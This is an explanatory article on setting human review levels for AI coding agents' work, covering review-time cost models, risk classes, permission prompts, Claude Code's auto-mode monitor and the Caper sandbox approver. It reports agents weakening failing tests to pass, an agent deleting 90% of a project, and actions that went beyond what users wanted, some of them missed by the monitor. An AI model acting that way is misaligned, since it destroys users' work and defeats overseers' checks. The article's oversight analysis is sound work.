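The critics' reply is strong for code because a company can't lose more than it owns, although its customers' losses can exceed that amount. Weitzman's worry about the choice of limit still applies, but much more to safeguards than to reading time. Raising the limit tenfold adds only about 11 minutes to the best review time, but it doubles the expected loss from each escaped defect. It therefore also doubles the most that a team should pay for a safeguard that would prevent such losses.

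### The costs of too much caution

Guarding against a catastrophe that can't happen also wastes time. If the example team believes its losses could reach 100 million minutes when the true cap is 1 million, it spends 63 minutes reading each change instead of 42. It loses 10 minutes per change, or about 170 hours a month, even after counting the extra defects it catches. The opposite mistake loses 26 minutes per change, so some caution is reasonable when the cap is uncertain. But that comparison leaves out the harm from delaying useful changes, such as security fixes, during the extra review.

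Too many precautions can make a disaster more likely, because users may turn them off. Zhong and colleagues found that users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports they studied, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

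## Setting different levels of review for different work

So far, every change in the running example has received the same review. In practice, a month of 1,000 changes includes spelling corrections, new features and edits to the code that charges customers' cards. A mistake in a help page does far less damage than a mistake in a payment, so a team that reviews both for the same length of time spends much of its time on low-risk changes.

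### Dividing review time by risk

Suppose the team sorts its changes into three classes. In each class, a defect takes 15 minutes to find on average and 30 minutes to repair, but the error rates and escape costs differ. The table compares the review-time rule with an even split of the same 211 hours of reading, which gives every change 12.7 minutes.

| Type of change | Changes per month | Error rate | Escape cost | Best review | Monthly escape loss under the rule | Monthly escape loss with an even split |
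|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and documents | 500 | 5% | 60 minutes | none | 1,500 minutes | 640 minutes |
| Features | 450 | 10% | 600 minutes | 20 minutes | 7,100 minutes | 11,600 minutes |
| Payments and access control | 50 | 10% | 20,000 minutes | 73 minutes | 750 minutes | 42,900 minutes |
| All changes | 1,000 | | | | 9,400 minutes | 55,000 minutes |

The first minute of reading saves an average of 133 minutes on a payment change, 3.8 minutes on a feature and 6 seconds on a test or document. The even split spends half of the reading time, 106 hours, on tests and documents, where it prevents only 14 hours of damage.

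Reading everything for longer helps but still wastes time. The best single review time for all three classes is 32 minutes, which adds up to 533 hours of reading a month. Repairs and damage bring the total loss to 820 hours a month, compared with 386 when each class has its own review time.

If the team has only 100 hours for reading, it should divide them so that the last minute spent on each class it reads saves the same amount. Each payment change then gets 60 minutes and each feature about 7. Both reviews are 13 minutes shorter, a much larger proportional cut for features than for payments. Escape losses rise to about 20,600 minutes, still far less than when 211 hours are divided evenly.

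The 60-minute figure for time lost when a defect in tests or documents escapes review is the most open to doubt. A faulty test can let later defects through, and agents sometimes weaken a failing test to make it pass. At a 5% error rate, reading these changes is worthwhile if an escaped defect wastes more than 330 minutes on average. A team could therefore put the tests for its payment code in the same review class as the code itself.

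### Changes in the wrong class

The savings depend on sorting the changes correctly. Suppose five of the 50 payment changes are misclassified as tests or documents, so nobody reads them. Each has an expected loss of 2,000 minutes, compared with about 91 minutes for a full review, its repairs and the remaining damage. Those five changes double the team's losses from defects that escape review, to about 19,000 minutes a month. If 14 of the 50 were in the wrong class, the team would do better to abandon the classes and read every change for 32 minutes.

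Reading documentation too closely does much less harm than leaving a payment change unread. Spending 73 minutes on a document wastes about 72 of them, so one unread payment change loses as much time as 27 documents read too closely. When a change looks like documentation but has more than a 0.7% chance of affecting payments, somebody should read at least some of it.

Reviewers can't be expected to sort changes well by eye, as most respondents to the LeadDev survey acknowledged. A pull request's title is a poor guide too, since an agent tidying up tests may also edit the function that charges cards. Software can check which files a change touches and which other code depends on them, and raise the change's review class if either involves payments. This works better than auditing a few of the unread changes. If five payment changes are hidden among 500 tests and documents, a random audit of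 ten has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

Reviewers already treat types of change differently, though they don't always agree on which are risky. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to proceed with various pull requests. For low-risk clean-up, 74% were willing if an AI had written the change, compared with 86% if a person had. For a refactor, which reorganises code and should leave its behaviour unchanged, the figures were 20% and 52%. The gap wasn't significantly related to respondents' reviewing experience.

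Public projects seem more relaxed about refactors. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. These projects skipped human review for 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of their refactors and 25% of their bug fixes. For pull requests written by people, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type. Skipping review of tests fits the example's figures, but skipping it for 41% of refactors is harder to justify unless good tests already cover the old behaviour.

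### Approving each action

A team can also vary when people step in. Approving each command can prevent damage that a later review can't undo, but a reviewer can rarely tell from one command whether the finished code will be right. Approving every command can also take longer than reviewing the finished feature. If an agent runs 200 commands and a person spends ten seconds approving each one, the approvals take about 33 minutes.

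Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

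In auto mode, an AI model, instead of the user, checks the agent's riskier actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Developers working on their own systems may be more careful than these testers, who had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Its data from real use are weaker evidence, because users chose which mode to work in. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

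Frequent prompts have little value because nearly all concern harmless commands. Suppose a dangerous command would waste 6,000 minutes, one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and people refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Each prompt then saves about 5 seconds on average but takes 10 seconds to answer. If the team requires approval only for a type of command that is dangerous one time in 100, each prompt saves about 8 minutes on average. Asking less often may also keep people more alert, since the testers became less careful as they answered more prompts.

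Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions by hand and interrupt more often. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted about 5% of work steps, compared with about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic thinks people change strategy as they gain experience, intervening when something goes wrong instead of checking every step. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of Claude Code's turns but objected to the result after about 46% of their prompts. Most corrections therefore came after the agent had finished a stretch of work. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so a team can't rely on it to ask for help when it needs it.

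People are more critical of plans than of single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may disagree with plans more often, but a plan also gives them something they can judge, such as which parts of the system the agent intends to change. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that oversight often starts before the agent does any work, with limits on what it may do and a jointly written plan. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, although METR's maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed tests.

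Frequent checkpoints might also make the agent's work worse. *The Intervention Penalty* (2026) argues this by comparing agents with micromanaged employees. But its evidence is a simulation in which a formula sets how much harm each intervention does. The simulation can show what would follow from such harm, but not whether interventions make real agents' work worse.

### Actions that still need approval

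Auto mode focuses review on actions that could do irreparable damage. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because version control can restore the old text. A model checks almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, and tries to block irreversible deletions, leaks of private data and changes to live systems. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over the approvals.

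In Anthropic's first published tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, and the agent could usually find another way to continue. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

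A person who sees only the text of a command may not be able to tell what it will do, however carefully they read it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files. In one project it removes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another, a changed configuration file makes it delete the source code and its history.

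Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace and records the effects. An AI approver then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. On 102 tasks with destructive behaviour hidden inside ordinary tools, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tools were harmless. Each system attempted each task only once.

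Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated workspace, so it turns off outside network access. A real agent may need that access to publish a package, email customers or delete a volume on a hosting company's servers. A person should still get a prompt before these actions. The prompt should describe the consequences as well as the command, because "Delete the live customer database" is easier to judge than a volume's serial number.

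In the example, agents could write tests and documents without approval prompts or routine human review. For features, they could work freely in an isolated environment and submit the result for a 20-minute review. For payments, someone would also approve the plan before work started and any action on the live system during the work.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests now

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent-written pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no review from any human other than the author. The sample covers public projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Sampling error alone is about 6 percentage points in either direction.

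The share of pull requests with a human reviewer ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor. These differences are hard to interpret because each agent accounts for only part of a small sample. They may also depend on which account the agent uses to submit its work. The developer who asked for the work can count as an independent reviewer if the agent opens the pull request from its own account, but counts as the author if the agent uses the developer's account.

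Whether agent pull requests receive more or less independent review than human ones depends on who counts as the author. Averaging across projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that 34.5% of merged agent pull requests had no human review and that only the developer who invoked the agent had reviewed another 40.1%. About 25% of agent pull requests had an independent reviewer if that developer counts as the author, and about 65% did if the agent does, compared with 48% of human pull requests.

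The cost formula depends on how many defects that developer catches. They know what they asked for, so they may quickly notice that the agent has built the wrong thing. But they may also share its misunderstanding, for example if they didn't specify which time zone the invoices should use.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, the share of merged agent pull requests that no human reviewed fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the 14% for pull requests by people. This is consistent with Amplifying's 44.3% because Agarwal and colleagues count a review by the developer who invoked the agent. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review instead became rarer. Public projects may have started with little review and added more, while that company started by reviewing nearly everything and ran short of reviewers.

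*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) analysed 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 and found that only one person was involved in 88.7% of them, including 78.9% in which that person both reviewed the work and added code to it. The study covers three agents in popular open-source projects, and many of the pull requests come from some very active projects with five or fewer contributors, where a developer may have nobody else to review the work. The classification has no category for pull requests without a human reviewer, so the study doesn't measure how common those were.

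People seem to spend more effort reviewing risky changes. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agent pull requests related to security received more than twice as many review comments as others, took longer to review and were less likely to be merged. However, the review times include waiting, and security changes may be more complicated than others.

Some teams control the amount of review by limiting the work they give their agents. *Pomona* (2026) describes a team at Bloomberg that used an agent to make small improvements to existing code. A team member started each task by hand, with a goal of one pull request a day, and the agent produced 39 in 55 working days. Most needed only a brief review. This method suits maintenance work that can wait, though few teams would want so little output from their agents.

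### Stricter rules after outages

After outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026, The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement.

NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reported that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect retail customers. Engineers working on these systems had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

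The narrower rule makes more sense under the cost formula. Suppose the example team responds to a failed payment by adding 20 minutes of review to every change. On features, the extra review prevents about 11 minutes of loss per change, so it wastes about 9 minutes. On tests and documents, it wastes almost 19 minutes per change. In total, the team wastes about 224 hours a month on extra review of these two classes, even though the failure was in neither.

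Requiring a second reviewer is most useful when that person knows something the first does not, such as how the live payment system is set up. In the basic search model, two people who each read for 37 minutes find only as many defects as one who reads for 73. In practice, they may find fewer, because both need time to understand the change and each may assume that the other will be careful.

### Measuring the inputs

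A team can estimate the search time m by planting known faults in changes it sends for review. If reviewers spend v minutes on each change and catch a share s of the planted faults, the exponential curve gives

m = v/ln(1/(1 − s))

If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted faults in 20-minute reviews, m is about 22 minutes, with a plausible range of 15 to 32. Anthropic's experiment is a good model for planting faults safely, because approving the planted command had no effect. For code, the team can put the faults in a copy that nobody can merge. Reviewers should know that the team plants faults, but not which changes contain them.

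A team can find out whether longer reviews catch more faults by planting some in the code and varying the review time. If reviewers find half of them in 20 minutes and barely more in 40, longer reviews won't help much, and the team needs a different kind of check to catch the rest.

Random audits, which need to be done separately for each class of work, can estimate the error rate q. Two people should separately read the agent's submitted version after the automated checks but before any human corrections. Suppose they read 100 features, and the first person finds 8 defects while the second finds 6, including 4 that the first also found. The second person found half of the first person's defects, which suggests that their 6 are about half of the total. The estimated total is then 12 defects, or an error rate of 12%, although the two people found only 10. The true number is probably higher,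 because both people tend to find the easy defects.

The team can calculate the escape cost L from incident records by adding up the hours spent tracing and repairing each defect that got through, correcting data and dealing with customers, then averaging across defects. The average should include small defects that someone quietly fixed, because leaving them out makes L too high. For payments, the team should also consider near misses, since past losses probably don't include the worst possible failure. Anthropic graded the actions in its flagged sessions from 0 for a fully reversible local mistake to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. A team could use the same scale for its near misses.

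A rough estimate of L is enough to set a review time. If a payment defect wastes 40,000 minutes but the team estimates 20,000, its reviews will be about 10 minutes too short, and the team will lose less than 5 minutes per change, or about four hours a month. The team can lose eight times as much by putting a single payment change in the wrong class.

A team can use its logs to measure the detection delay, which is the number of days between the merge that introduced a defect and the first report of a problem. It should use changes that are at least a year old, because the only known defects in recent changes are those that someone found quickly. The delay determines how long a trial of lighter review has to last. Suppose half of the defects that get past review take more than 60 days to be found. If each undiscovered defect has the same chance of being found each day, only 29% will be found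 within 30 days, so a first month with no reported defects is weak evidence that the lighter review is safe.

### When to loosen or tighten review

When reviewers start to find fewer defects, planted faults help a team tell whether the agents have improved or the reviewers are missing more.

| What the team notices | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find fewer defects but catch as many planted faults as before | Agents make fewer mistakes | Shorten reviews in that class |
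| Reviewers find fewer defects and catch fewer planted faults | Reviewers are tired, rushed or out of practice | Reduce their load or improve the checks |
| Audits find more defects in one class | Agents make more mistakes there | Lengthen reviews in that class and look for a shared cause |
| Agents get a new model, new tools or a new type of task | Old error rates may no longer apply | Go back to the earlier level of review until audits provide new rates |
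| A serious defect escapes or nearly does | Agents have too much access, or a change is in the wrong class | Restrict the access and review related changes |

When defects are harder to find, longer reviews are worthwhile only if the defects could do a lot of damage. If m doubles to 30 minutes in the example, the best review time for a payment change rises from 73 to 126 minutes. For a feature, the best review time stays at about 19 minutes, and twice as many defects get through. The team would gain more from making features easier to check than from reviewing them for longer.

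A team should loosen review for one class of work at a time, starting with work that is easy to undo. For features, it can shorten reviews as the error rate falls and stop routine review when audits show a rate clearly below 2.6%. A better safeguard can also justify lighter review, even if the agents haven't improved. If a new backup reduces the loss from a missed payment defect from 20,000 minutes to 2,000, the best review length falls from 73 minutes to 39. The team should continue some random audits after routine review stops.

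Teams can tighten review faster, since a few weeks of unnecessary reading usually do less harm than a few weeks of missed payment defects. But emergency rules tend to outlast the emergency unless they have an end date, like the 90-day limit on Amazon's reported reset. In 90 days, the example team's agents submit about 150 payment changes. Reviewers would find about 15 defects in them at the old error rate, and 7 or 8 if the rate had halved. This sample is large enough to reveal a large improvement but not a small one, so the team should decide before the period starts what result would let it return to shorter reviews.
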